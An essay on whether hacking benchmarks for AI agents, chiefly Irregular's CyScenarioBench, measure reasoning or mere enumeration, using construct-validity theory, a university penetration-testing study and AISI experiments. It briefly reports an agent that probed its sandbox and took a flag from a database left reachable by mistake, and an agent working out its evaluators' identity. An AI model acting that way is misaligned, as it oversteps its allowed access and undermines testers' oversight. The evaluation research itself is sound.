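# Do realistic hacking tests with hidden misconfigurations measure an AI system's reasoning or its skill at enumeration?

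## How AI hacking skill is tested, and the claim in dispute

AI developers and independent testers measure how well language models can break into computer systems, mainly to judge how much a model could help an attacker. Developers report the results in the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, has separate entries for capture-the-flag tasks, a cyber range and external evaluations by Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI laboratories. Some tests take place in simulated companies with web applications, internal wikis and servers, where the designers have left readable passwords and careless settings for the model to find. Irregular holds that success in these environments shows reasoning, because they are new and private and no model can have memorised them. That inference is open to doubt, since a model might also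 succeed by checking patiently or by recognising a familiar kind of mistake.

### Agents, flags and ranges

These tests evaluate an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, running tools on a computer, reading the results and choosing its next action. A program called a scaffold or harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output.

The earliest tests of AI hacking skill were multiple-choice questions. Later tests had models attempt challenges taken from hacking competitions or modelled on them, which were harder but "often unrealistic", according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Knowing about hacking and doing it are rather different abilities. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40% in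 multi-step contests against an opponent.

The competition challenges are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the designers hide a secret string, the flag, behind some weakness, and the solver submits it to prove success. In the most common format, each task is an independent puzzle in one field, such as cryptography or web security. A cyber range is a larger environment that simulates a network of several machines, on which the agent attempts a multi-step attack. Human security teams also use ranges to practise responding to incidents and defending a network.

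On a range, the agent often has to find a misconfiguration or a leak rather than a flaw in the software. A misconfiguration is a setting that exposes data or access by mistake, such as a storage folder that any visitor can open or an administrator's page that still accepts the factory password. A leak is information that helps an attack and is left where an outsider can read it, such as a password on a wiki page. Test builders have good reason to include both. Security misconfiguration is A02 in the 2025 list of leading web risks from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A02:2025*. The new list puts more weight on supply chains and on failures of design and configuration than on traditional coding errors alone, according to ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025).

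Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes a later benchmark by the same company, gives the clearest account of how a run works. Before the run, the testers fix the environment (the system under attack), the objective (such as reading a protected file) and the configuration. The configuration covers where the agent starts, which tools and credentials it has, and its time limit or token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write). The flag is a hidden value that becomes readable only once the agent has achieved the objective, so a program can confirm success. Irregular also places markers along the way, such as unique file names and database entries, to provide evidence of partial progress. Where a partial result needs interpreting, experts read the trace, the full record of the agent's actions and what it saw.

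The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the run. A headline score can then be either the share of scenarios solved at least once or the average success rate across attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once but averaged 28% success across attempts.

### CyScenarioBench

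Those 11 scenarios belong to the benchmark whose argument is in dispute. Irregular explains its method and reasons in *CyScenarioBench*, an undated post marked as a working draft. Irregular objects that most existing tests are short and isolated. A short task leaves no room for errors to accumulate or for a strategy to reach a dead end, and both are common in real intrusions. A model may write good code and analyse a network competently but still fail when it has to use those skills in sequence or recover from a problem it caused.

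Irregular's designers start each scenario by studying a real cyber incident. They extract the decisions the attackers made, the constraints they worked under and the conditions they found, turn these into an attack tree, and then build a new environment that resembles a real organisation. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of reaching it branching out below. Each step has preconditions, such as an account the attacker must hold to access a certain server. Irregular also notes the capability each step requires and the features of the environment it depends on. The designers therefore know what options the agent had at a given point and can compare them with what it chose.

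The benchmark has three nested levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What Irregular takes it to measure | Drawback Irregular names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Exercises one elementary skill, such as generating code | Baseline skill | No sequencing or adaptation |
| Path | Follows one branch of an attack tree through several steps | Planning, decisions, keeping track over a long run | Covers only part of an operation |
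| Campaign | Carries out a full simulated attack with several possible routes | Competence from end to end, adaptation, recovery | Hard to design; risk of contamination |

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. Irregular lists it as a risk of its most ambitious level, which is presumably one reason for the scenarios' secrecy.

Much of the work has gone into realism. The networks run ordinary operating systems and applications, with monitoring tools that react to an intruder. In some scenarios the agent has to find a password in a recording of a simulated meeting. The agent can also try to deceive simulated employees, whose security awareness varies by role. There are also complete web applications, login portals and internal wikis, with misconfigurations and legacy systems among them. Irregular writes that the weaknesses and leaks on these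 surfaces "require systematic enumeration rather than direct exploitation."

Enumeration means listing and checking a target's pages, hosts, accounts and settings one after another. It is ordinary, necessary work for any intruder, and the sentence describes it fairly. But a few paragraphs later, Irregular presents success in the same environments as evidence of reasoning.

### From "not memorised" to "reasoned"

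Irregular does not lay out its argument step by step, but it is easy to reconstruct from two neighbouring passages of the post and the company's other writing.

1. Models can pass older tests from memory. Once a challenge and its solution are on the web, they can enter the training data, and a good score may then show only recall, the reproduction of a known solution.
2. New, private environments prevent this. Irregular builds the layouts, constraints and decision sequences from scratch, uses no published challenges and releases nothing.
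3. Finding the leaks in such an environment takes systematic enumeration, and carrying the attack through takes adaptation.
4. So success reflects reasoning.

People who build these tests agree on premise 1. Premise 2 is sound as far as recall of a particular scenario goes, though Irregular states it with varying strength. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* makes the same case for another private suite, a set of single-skill puzzles. It claims that secrecy *limits* opportunities to memorise patterns and gives an "often cleaner signal" than public tests, which is modest and hard to dispute. The CyScenarioBench post makes the stronger claim that secrecy *ensures* that performance reflects reasoning ability.

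The stronger wording works only if memory and reasoning are the only ways to pass, so that removing one isolates the other. A system can also pass in at least two other ways. It can use enumeration, which Irregular names in premise 3, or recognition, which is seeing that a new target resembles a familiar kind of weakness and trying that kind first. If reasoning is to mean something separate from these, it is drawing a conclusion that isn't contained in any single observation and using it to choose the next action.

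Suppose a simulated company has a database password on an old wiki page. One agent opens all four hundred pages in order and tries every string that looks like a password on every login it has found. A second opens the onboarding notes for new staff first, because its training data contained many stories about passwords in such notes. A third reads on one page that the finance team replaced its reporting tool last month, and on another that the old tool had its own database account. It concludes that the account may still be active and looks for the password. All three submit the same flag. None had seen the company before, so premise 2 holds for each, but only the third did anything that premise 4 describes.

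Recognition is a particular worry with Irregular's scenarios because they are modelled on real incidents. Real incidents generate public reports, and language models train on public text. A scenario modelled on such an incident has a new layout but, by design, an old kind of mistake. Irregular says that its design choices keep models from relying on "memorized exploitation patterns or familiar network topologies". A new layout does keep models from relying on familiar topologies, but it is much harder to see how it keeps them from relying on memorized patterns when the scenario's realism depends on weaknesses that real attackers have used.

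Irregular's post also contains a better argument than novelty. The company puts most weight on what it calls orchestration, the coordination of many techniques, sources of information and decisions over the course of an operation. An agent moving between compromised machines has to work out which credentials open which hosts, when to press on, when to deepen its hold on the current machine, and how to avoid setting off the monitoring. This sounds much more like reasoning than enumeration, and in a large, well-guarded network it probably has to be. In a small network with ten credentials and ten hosts, however, an agent can try all hundred combinations without any picture of the network, provided that no alarm or lockout stops it. Whether success shows reasoning therefore depends on the size of the environments, the speed of the defences and the token budget, none of which the post specifies.

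The post also contains no tasks, traces or scores, and no study that separates enumeration, recognition and reasoning. Irregular says openly that it keeps environments and evaluation designs private and shares only aggregate findings. Premise 2 depends on this secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking premise 4 by reading what the agents did. Irregular does list some relevant measurements, including how far an agent's choices diverge from the best available policy. An agent that checks everything in order should usually diverge a long way. But the post gives neither values for this measure nor a way to calculate it, and Irregular concedes that its tools for tracking errors and the agent's grasp of the situation over long runs are still coarse. It also acknowledges that any simulation is artificial and that work is lacking on several agents acting together and on different sampling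 settings, but it does not mention the possibility that enumeration alone could earn a good score.

Irregular comes closer to addressing this problem in its later FrontierCyber post, where it writes that success on a publicly known vulnerability can mix reasoning, adaptation, exploit development and recall. A score should be treated as a mixture of this kind, and someone has to establish how much each component contributes. Scores on the private scenarios should be treated the same way, with enumeration and recognition added to the list.

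### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before anyone tested a language model. They wanted to measure traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and they had only test scores to go on. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the unobservable ability or trait, called the "construct", that it is said to measure. In the classic statement of this idea, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) put the investigator's problem as a question: "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

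Their main example shows how to answer the question. Suppose that students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Once the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, rival explanations become relevant. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. The tester can then use more data to decide between the explanations. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and are almost unrelated to career aims or social class, ambition becomes a poor explanation. If the tester had collected only the evidence that fitted anxiety, it would not have ruled out ambition.

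Cronbach and Meehl also distinguish using a test to predict an outcome from using it to measure an ability, two uses that are easy to confuse in hacking tests. They note that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, CyScenarioBench might predict well which models could break into real companies even if every success in it came from enumeration, because real companies also leave passwords on wikis. A security team could reasonably be satisfied with that. The claim in dispute is that the score measures reasoning, which matters most to anyone forecasting how a model will do where enumeration is not enough.

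Two now-standard checks on construct validity go back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959). For convergent validity, a test should correlate with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that work in a different way. For discriminant validity, it should correlate less with tests of other abilities. Testers tend to forget the second check, but a test can fail by correlating too highly with a test of something it was supposed to differ from.

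Campbell and Fiske's standard example is a test of social intelligence, whose parts R. L. Thorndike compared in 1936 with those of a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the mental-alertness part that used a similar kind of exercise. The social parts had at least as much in common with ordinary memory, comprehension and vocabulary tests as with each other, so the data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate ability. If scores on CyScenarioBench correlated with scores on a pure enumeration exercise as closely as with scores on other tests of reasoning, they would likewise give no support to the claim that the benchmark measures reasoning as distinct from enumeration.

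Campbell and Fiske warn that two tests can agree merely because they share a procedure, since every test combines an ability with a procedure for measuring it. Hacking tests have much of their procedure in common, including the harness, the tools, the flag and the budget. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that the pairing of model and harness made a difference of up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack and defend at once. So agreement between two of Irregular's own suites would be weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a test of reasoning that involves no hacking.

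Builders of language-model benchmarks have been slow to adopt these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Their sample excludes tests that companies release without peer review, so the finding doesn't apply directly to Irregular, but several of their recommendations are closely relevant. Where an ability has no agreed definition, they suggest at least stating what it excludes, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". Irregular has done this. They also recommend measuring the components of a composite ability separately and controlling for other skills the task happens to require, for instance by testing those skills alone first. For CyScenarioBench, that would mean a separate score for enumeration, which the post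 doesn't include.

Even with such a score, the divergence check is harder to run on language models than on people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the problem with mathematics tests. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, but if their mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with their scores on geography trivia, nobody has shown that the benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical. Language models tend to produce this pattern because larger models are better at nearly everything. Kearns cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73 and a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in results. Kearns argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size. A high correlation between CyScenarioBench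 and a respected reasoning test would therefore be little evidence that CyScenarioBench measures reasoning, since it would probably correlate with an enumeration exercise as well. To distinguish the two skills, a tester would have to compare models of similar size and look for cases where one model is better at checking everything and another is better at working out where to look.

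## What enumeration is, and when it is enough

Professionals use the word "enumeration" for a range of work, some of it less mechanical than the rest. Clancy (2022), in *What Is Enumeration in Ethical Hacking?*, defines it as "systematically probing a target for information". Clancy writes for EC-Council, which certifies ethical hackers, also known as penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems. These testers look for the names of users, machines, shared folders and directories, along with details of the operating system and web server. Clancy also counts trying default passwords as enumeration, so the word covers attempts to gain access as well as listing what is there.

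The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, places this work in a discovery phase before the attack. Testers first collect names, addresses and software versions, then compare them with databases of known weaknesses and with their own knowledge. A vulnerability scanner is a program that makes this comparison automatically. People are much slower but can find new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner may miss. A successful attack often exposes more of the network, and the testers then return to discovery.

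### Three grades

The simplest kind of enumeration is working through a fixed list. A program requests each folder name on a list of common ones from a web server, and the list stays the same whatever the program finds. A harder kind is deciding what to look for next. A tester who learns that a site runs a certain blogging program might check the pages that program usually installs. The hardest kind is noticing that an item matters. An agent can open a wiki page that contains a password and miss it because the page also contains forty other odd strings and unrelated text.

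Deciding and noticing sometimes involve reasoning, but a lookup table can handle much of both. *The Agent Web Model* (2020), a formal description of web hacking meant for training agents by trial and error, separates links that any visitor can see from hidden ones that an attacker has to infer from a file's contents. Clues include a comment that mentions another file, a keyword that reveals which software the site runs, or a word that recurs so often that a folder may well have the same name. The paper's suggested methods for turning these clues into new places to look range from a simple dictionary, which lists the usual files for each program, to neural networks that process language. An agent with a good enough dictionary can decide where to look next without drawing any conclusion about the particular company it is attacking. A language model has presumably learned a very large dictionary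 of this kind from its training data.

### Two hundred places to look

An example with invented numbers shows when listing and checking are enough. Suppose a company has 200 places to look, such as pages, folders and mailboxes, and 3 of them each hold one useful fact: the address of a server, the name of an account on it, and the account's password. An agent opens the places in random order and never opens one twice.

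Any given fact is equally likely to turn up at any point, so finding it takes (200 + 1) / 2 = 100.5 openings on average. To find all three, the agent must reach the last one. The three facts split the other 197 places into four stretches that average 49.25 places each. The agent has to open the places in the first three stretches plus the three that hold the facts, which takes 3 × 49.25 + 3 = 150.75 openings on average, or about 151. A program can do either number of openings with little work.

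These averages assume that the agent recognizes a useful fact when it sees one. Suppose instead that it doesn't, that the facts work only together, and that nothing confirms a partial success. The agent can then read all 200 places and still not know which three items to combine. There are 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400 possible triples, and an agent guessing blindly would have to try about half of them on average.

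Now suppose the agent can tell when each guess is right, and each correct guess lets it move on to the next. The server answers when the agent tries the right address, the login page shows a wrong-password error instead of an unknown-user error when the account name is right, and the right password lets the agent in. The agent can go through the 200 items once for the address, once for the account and once for the password, which takes at most 600 checks.

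When an agent gets feedback after each step, it can work through a separate list of possibilities for each fact, so a fourth fact adds at most 200 checks. Without feedback, each additional fact multiplies the number of combinations, and a fourth would raise it to about 65 million. Real attacks tend to give this feedback, because a password either works or doesn't. An agent working through one of Irregular's attack trees can usually see when it has met the precondition for a step. The number of steps in a successful attack is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and weaker still when the steps are misconfigurations. NIST notes that misconfigured settings, particularly insecure defaults, are usually easy to exploit, so an agent that has found one has little left to do.

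Whether 1.3 million tries is too many depends on speed and the defences. A program that makes a thousand tries a second would try all the triples in 22 minutes. An agent that makes one tool call per try, at 500 calls an hour, would need about 109 days. A login page that locks after ten failures would stop both.

Even a slight ability to notice what matters also makes the problem much smaller. If the agent can discard 190 of the 200 items because they don't look like addresses, account names or passwords, only 120 triples remain. It can do that by recognition, since passwords, for example, tend to look different from ordinary text.

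### ARTEMIS on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has useful data on how much enumeration can achieve on a real network. Ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents tested the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) on 12 subnets. The researchers planted nothing in the networks. Each participant had an ordinary student account. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work at least ten hours.

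The researchers also built their own agent scaffold, ARTEMIS. A supervising model works from a long to-do list and hands tasks to sub-agents that run in parallel, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated several supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. The results describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

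Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 to 8, and for technical complexity. If the participant had exploited the weakness, the complexity score was the difficulty of finding it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant had only confirmed that it existed, the complexity score was the difficulty of finding it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it.

On this measure the mixed-model ARTEMIS came second of 15 entrants with 95.2 points, behind only the best of the ten professionals, who scored 111.4. Nine of its eleven submissions were valid, compared with six of eleven for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh with 53.2 points. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS misread the server's response. It reported that it had logged in with default credentials because the server had returned a success code, but the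 server had sent it back to the login page.

The cost comparison also needs care. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for certain versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person.

Lin and colleagues conclude that AI agents have an advantage in "systematic enumeration", along with parallel work and cost. They base this on how the participants worked. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately assigned a sub-agent to it, and up to eight could run at once. One of the best professionals noted a directory server in the scan results to investigate later but never went back to it, although other participants reported it as vulnerable. This is decent evidence that ARTEMIS is good at keeping track of leads. However, the study doesn't measure how much of the network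 each participant covered, so it doesn't show whose enumeration was the most complete.

The researchers also rated how hard each weakness was to find, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their appendix lists every finding, and none of the valid ones has a rating of 5 or a rating above 6.

| Rating | What finding the weakness takes | Professionals | ARTEMIS (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using documented, intended functions | 13 | 1 |
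| 2 | A vulnerability scanner | 29 | 7 |
| 3 | Trivial manual enumeration | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | Public hacking tools or nontrivial manual enumeration | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | A simple custom script, or chaining with another weakness | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of ARTEMIS's 15 valid findings needed at most trivial manual enumeration, as did 57 of the professionals' 69. On this network, enumeration was therefore enough for most of the findings by both humans and AI. The ratings apply to the weaknesses, not to how participants found them, so ARTEMIS may have used cleverer methods than it needed. Many of the easy findings were also severe. For example, factory passwords on server-management consoles counted as critical and earned the full 8 points for severity. The mixed-model ARTEMIS got more than half of its total score from severity.

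The only finding rated 6 is a password that a professional found in a shared folder open to everyone, the kind of leak that test designers plant. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS reported that anyone could read 14 shared folders on one machine. The professional's folder may not have been among those 14, but the two reports illustrate the difference between listing open folders and noticing what is inside one.

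Further trials support the idea that noticing was the weak point. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had the GPT-5 version look for each one with five levels of help. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. In their results table, it found the target in 7 of 12 attempts with high, medium or low hints, but in only 1 of 8 when given just general information or the name of the host. (The paper's text contradicts the table on which hints led to one of the four, and would make that last figure zero.) The researchers infer that ARTEMIS has more trouble identifying a pattern of weakness than carrying out the attack. That is tentative with so few attempts, but it fits the agent's tendency to submit a finding and move on, while the best professionals dug deeper. On a device for controlling computers remotely through a browser, it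 reported some careless web settings but missed that anyone could take over the Windows machine behind it, which 80% of the professionals found. This was partly because ARTEMIS couldn't operate a graphical interface.

That handicap helped elsewhere. Six of the ten professionals got into a server-management console through a modern web page, but none got into an older one because their browsers refused its outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS, working from the command line, got into the older one. The professionals missed it because of their tools, and finding it took no deeper understanding of the network.

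GPT-5's score on a network of 8,000 hosts depended heavily on the scaffold. It scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, an academic scaffold. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. The scaffolds other than ARTEMIS mostly submitted weaknesses that a scanner would find, sometimes after one further step such as confirming that a service let anyone in. The scaffold made little difference on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks on single machines. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. The most natural explanation for the larger gap on the network is that ARTEMIS supplied persistence and bookkeeping, which enumeration needs but short puzzles mostly don't. ARTEMIS also wrote tailored instructions for each sub-agent, which may account for some of the gain,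 and with a single run per configuration, some of it may be luck.

The test conditions also favored anyone who checked many things. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Nobody in the study faced the risk of discovery that scanning thousands of hosts would have carried against active defenders.

### Ten web challenges

A smaller experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten test websites, each modelled on a real weakness, that the company built with Wiz, a cloud-security firm. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and Irregular notes that later models have progressed further. An experienced human tester first solved all ten challenges to make sure they were fair.

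All three models solved the same nine challenges. The expected cost of a success, including failed attempts, was under $1 for six of them and between $1 and $10 for the other three, which the models solved in only 30 to 60% of runs.

The researchers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the challenges and, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, asked for all ten flags. The agents often found several flags in a run, but they no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between subdomains, tested surface-level problems and seldom followed a promising lead through. The human tester, in contrast, concentrated on a site once it showed interesting signs. The agents had already shown that they could exploit the same weaknesses, so the added difficulty was in deciding where to work.

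Irregular describes how four of the ten challenges went, and they differ a lot in what they demanded:

- In Shark, the weakness was a folder called "uploads" that was open to the internet. The agents had standard tools for guessing folder names but wrote their own scripts and word lists instead. In runs where the list lacked the word "uploads", they failed, and spent their time on more sophisticated attacks. The successes came from listing and nothing else.
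- In Bank Actuator, an agent looked at the date format and layout of an ordinary error page and identified the software framework behind it. It then went straight to a diagnostic page for which that framework is known, and had the flag in six steps. This success came from a telling detail. It's a clear case of recognition, and Irregular calls it "pattern recognition" too.
- In VibeCodeApp, Gemini 2.5 Pro found public documentation for developers, used a function described there to create an app, received a temporary access pass in return, and entered a protected chat with it. That took 23 steps.
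- In GitHub Secrets, the password was in the public history of the company's code, away from the site under attack. No agent looked there in any run.

Irregular presents VibeCodeApp as evidence of multi-step reasoning, and it is the best candidate of the four. The agent had to see that a credential issued for one purpose would also give it access somewhere else. But the documentation described the possible access points, and the credential either worked or it didn't, so the agent could also have reached the flag by working through a series of short lists. Irregular credits the agent's efficiency to the well-documented site and clearly defined target. Only the trace could show whether the agent reasoned or enumerated, and the post doesn't include it. The remaining six challenges were all solved, but the post describes only the weakness in each and not the steps the agent took, so we can't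 tell whether it succeeded by enumerating or by noticing a telling detail.

The researchers also tried an agent on a real incident. An alert had shown somebody using a cloud server's credentials from an unfamiliar computer, but the server's public address showed only a blank error page. They gave the agent a few folders found in an earlier search that used a list of about 60,000 names. (Irregular says three folders, and Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, which otherwise gives nearly the same account, says about five.) The agent made some 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all of them elaborate attacks on those folders, without success. A human investigator then took about five minutes to run a list of 350,000 names, find the management page of a messaging program, and log in with its default password.

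The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and had not been given a starting point. Still, it is surprising that the agent theorised about a sophisticated flaw while the investigator succeeded with a longer list, since one might expect the reverse.

Irregular concludes that agents did worse on challenges that required broad enumeration, whereas Lin and colleagues count systematic enumeration among the agents' strengths. The grades of enumeration partly reconcile these findings. ARTEMIS's scaffold kept a to-do list and assigned a sub-agent to every lead, which makes it fairly easy to run lists and follow them up. The agents in the web challenges had to decide for themselves when a list was too short or when they were searching in the wrong place, and they did this badly. The targets also differed, because 8,000 real hosts nearly always had another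 weakness to find, so missing one mattered little, while each web challenge had one intended way in.

Agents sometimes widen a search without being told to. In one of Irregular's tests, an agent that had run out of ideas for attacking a website explored its sandbox, found a database that the testers had left reachable by mistake, and took the flag from there.

### Whether good enumeration is already reasoning

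The distinction between enumeration and reasoning may seem artificial. A large target has more places to look than anyone can check, so an attacker has to choose among them, and choosing well seems to require understanding the target. On this view, an agent that successfully enumerates a large company has already reasoned.

This is partly right. In the example with 200 places, an agent that can open only 50 of them in random order will find all three facts in about 1.5% of runs. If an agent finds all three in most runs, patience can't explain its success, and it must be choosing well which places to open.

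But a large target forces fewer choices than its size suggests. Every professional in the ARTEMIS study began by mapping the subnets with automatic scans, and a scanner can cover thousands of hosts without anyone deciding which are interesting. In the web challenges, the agents chose badly when given a broad target but still found several flags, at a cost of $1 to $10 per success. Where a target has many weaknesses and checks are cheap, poor choices mostly raise the cost of success.

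An agent can also choose well without reasoning about the target, and much good enumeration uses only what single observations show. An agent that opens the onboarding notes first is making a sensible bet that it would make at any company. The agent in Bank Actuator made an excellent choice in the same way, by matching an error page to a framework.

Some enumeration does involve reasoning, and the real incident may be an example. The alert showed that somebody had obtained the server's credentials, yet the server's public address appeared to have nothing on it. Together, though not separately, these facts suggest a hidden page, and the investigator described the first step as trusting the alert that something was hidden there. If that is why the investigator kept looking, the decision was reasoning, even though the search itself only ran through a fixed list. But an agent with a standing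 rule to try a longer list whenever a short one fails would have done the same, at this company or any other.

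## What reasoning adds, and how it would show in a run

A trace records the order in which an agent saw things and acted, so it can sometimes distinguish an investigator who understood the alert from an agent that only had a rule about longer lists. An agent that acts on conclusions not found in any single observation should combine facts from different places, choose some tests because they distinguish between two explanations, drop a plan when the evidence goes against it, and rule out some routes without trying them. Enumeration alone can also produce behavior that resembles each of these signs.

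### Four signs in a trace

Suppose the staff directory on a company's portal shows that a technician left in March. A wiki page says that the nightly backup runs under that technician's account, and a log shows that last night's backup succeeded. No page states that the account is still open, but together they imply it, and an agent that joins these facts tries that account before any other. An agent that collects forty account names and tries them in alphabetical order will also reach it. A reader can tell the two apart by the order of events, since the first agent read all three pages and then went straight to that account.

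In another run, the portal rejects a password that the agent found on the wiki. Someone may have changed the password, or the portal may accept logins only from the office network. To tell which, the agent tries its own ordinary account, which is known to be valid. An agent that was only working through possibilities would have no reason to do this, because it can't bring the agent any closer to the flag. Trying the next password on the list can look similar, but an agent can do that by enumeration alone.

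Some made-up numbers show why the two tests differ. Suppose the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely. If the network is the problem, a login with the agent's own account will certainly fail. If the password is out of date, that login will fail only 5% of the time, through some unrelated fault. A failure therefore raises the probability of the network explanation from 50% to 1 / 1.05, or about 95%, and a success rules it out. The next password on the list would certainly fail if the network is the problem, and would fail, say, 99% of the time if the password is out of date, so its failure would raise the probability only from 50% to about 50.3%.

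Dropping a plan because of new evidence is easy to confuse with running out of things to try. Suppose an agent is guessing passwords for a document archive described on an old wiki page when it reads a newer notice that the company emptied the archive last year and moved the files to a shared drive. It turns to the drive with most of its guesses unused. An agent that leaves the archive after a fixed limit of fifty guesses also changes course, but not in response to evidence. The timing of the change matters, and so does whether it lasts, because an agent that returns to the archive twenty steps later hasn't really used the notice. In Irregular and Wiz's real incident, the agent stuck to its plan and kept attacking the same few folders.

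Finally, an agent might find a password for a test server and a network diagram showing that the server has no connection to the customer database the agent is after, and so leave the password alone. This sign is the hardest to interpret, because an agent that never noticed the password or ran out of budget would also leave it unused. The trace is most convincing if the agent opened the pages with the password and the diagram, had plenty of budget left and used the other passwords it found. Ruling out a route is also the sign least like enumeration, which works by trying routes. But if the diagram is out of date, an agent that trusted it can miss the flag and score lower than one that tried everything.

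An agent can show some of these signs through recognition alone. Former employees' accounts often stay open, which is a standard lesson in security, so an agent might look for such accounts at any company. To count as evidence of reasoning, the inference has to depend on facts specific to this company, such as last night's backup. One occurrence isn't enough either, because an agent trying accounts at random will sometimes pick the right one just after reading the right pages.

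### A misconfiguration in AISI's own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an attack path that nobody had planted in a real system for a test. AISI is a government body that tests AI models. Over two weeks, its staff had several frontier models look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its research platform, a separate version for trying out changes. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but held no real data. The staff assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted other researchers' data or credentials.

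They tried three methods, each of which took more human effort to set up than the one before:

- A commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code.
- An autonomous agent, which AISI's engineers built with the institute's own evaluation software, attacked the staging copy from the researcher's account.
- A security researcher directed a model step by step, approved every action before it ran, and followed up the best leads by hand while the model went on enumerating.

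The code review produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise. It was the easiest method to start, but it required the most human hours because experienced engineers had to sort the reports. The other two methods both found the same previously unknown misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. Exploiting it took a chain of five independent steps, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers considered the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

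AISI doesn't name the models, describe the five steps or publish a trace. Joining facts is the most likely of the four signs, but AISI's summary isn't detailed enough to confirm it. If the early steps brought no visible gain, the agent must have seen how they would fit together. If each step visibly worked or failed, however, the agent could have found them one list at a time, as in the example with 200 places to look.

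The engineers were judging the path, not how the model found it. An unintuitive path is some evidence against recognition, since it presumably didn't resemble a familiar mistake. But it is hardly any evidence against enumeration, which doesn't rely on intuition and may work best where people's intuitions mislead them.

Two other details are less favourable to reasoning. AISI's more advanced monitoring system flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials, which looks more like trying routes than ruling them out, though a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing. In the code review, models also reported flaws that other parts of the code already dealt with, because they hadn't cross-checked, which is a failure to connect facts from different places. Neither detail necessarily concerns the run that found the five-step chain. The summary includes nothing about choosing tests or dropping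 plans. The autonomous agent found the chain without a researcher picking its leads, which is impressive, and I suspect some reasoning went into it, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

### What a sandboxed agent worked out

AISI's earlier study, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026), gives more detail about what the agent saw. AISI staff placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for safe testing. They blocked its access to the outside network, apart from internal connections to language models, and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed.

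The agent identified AISI by name, but this took little inference. Domain names in the network settings referred to AISI, as did certificates, the files servers use to prove their identity. The agent had to look in the right places and notice these references. It also worked out an employee's full name from a username in another settings file, which took a small inference beyond what the file stated. Hardware identifiers and version strings revealed the cloud provider, much as an error page revealed the software framework in one of Irregular's web challenges.

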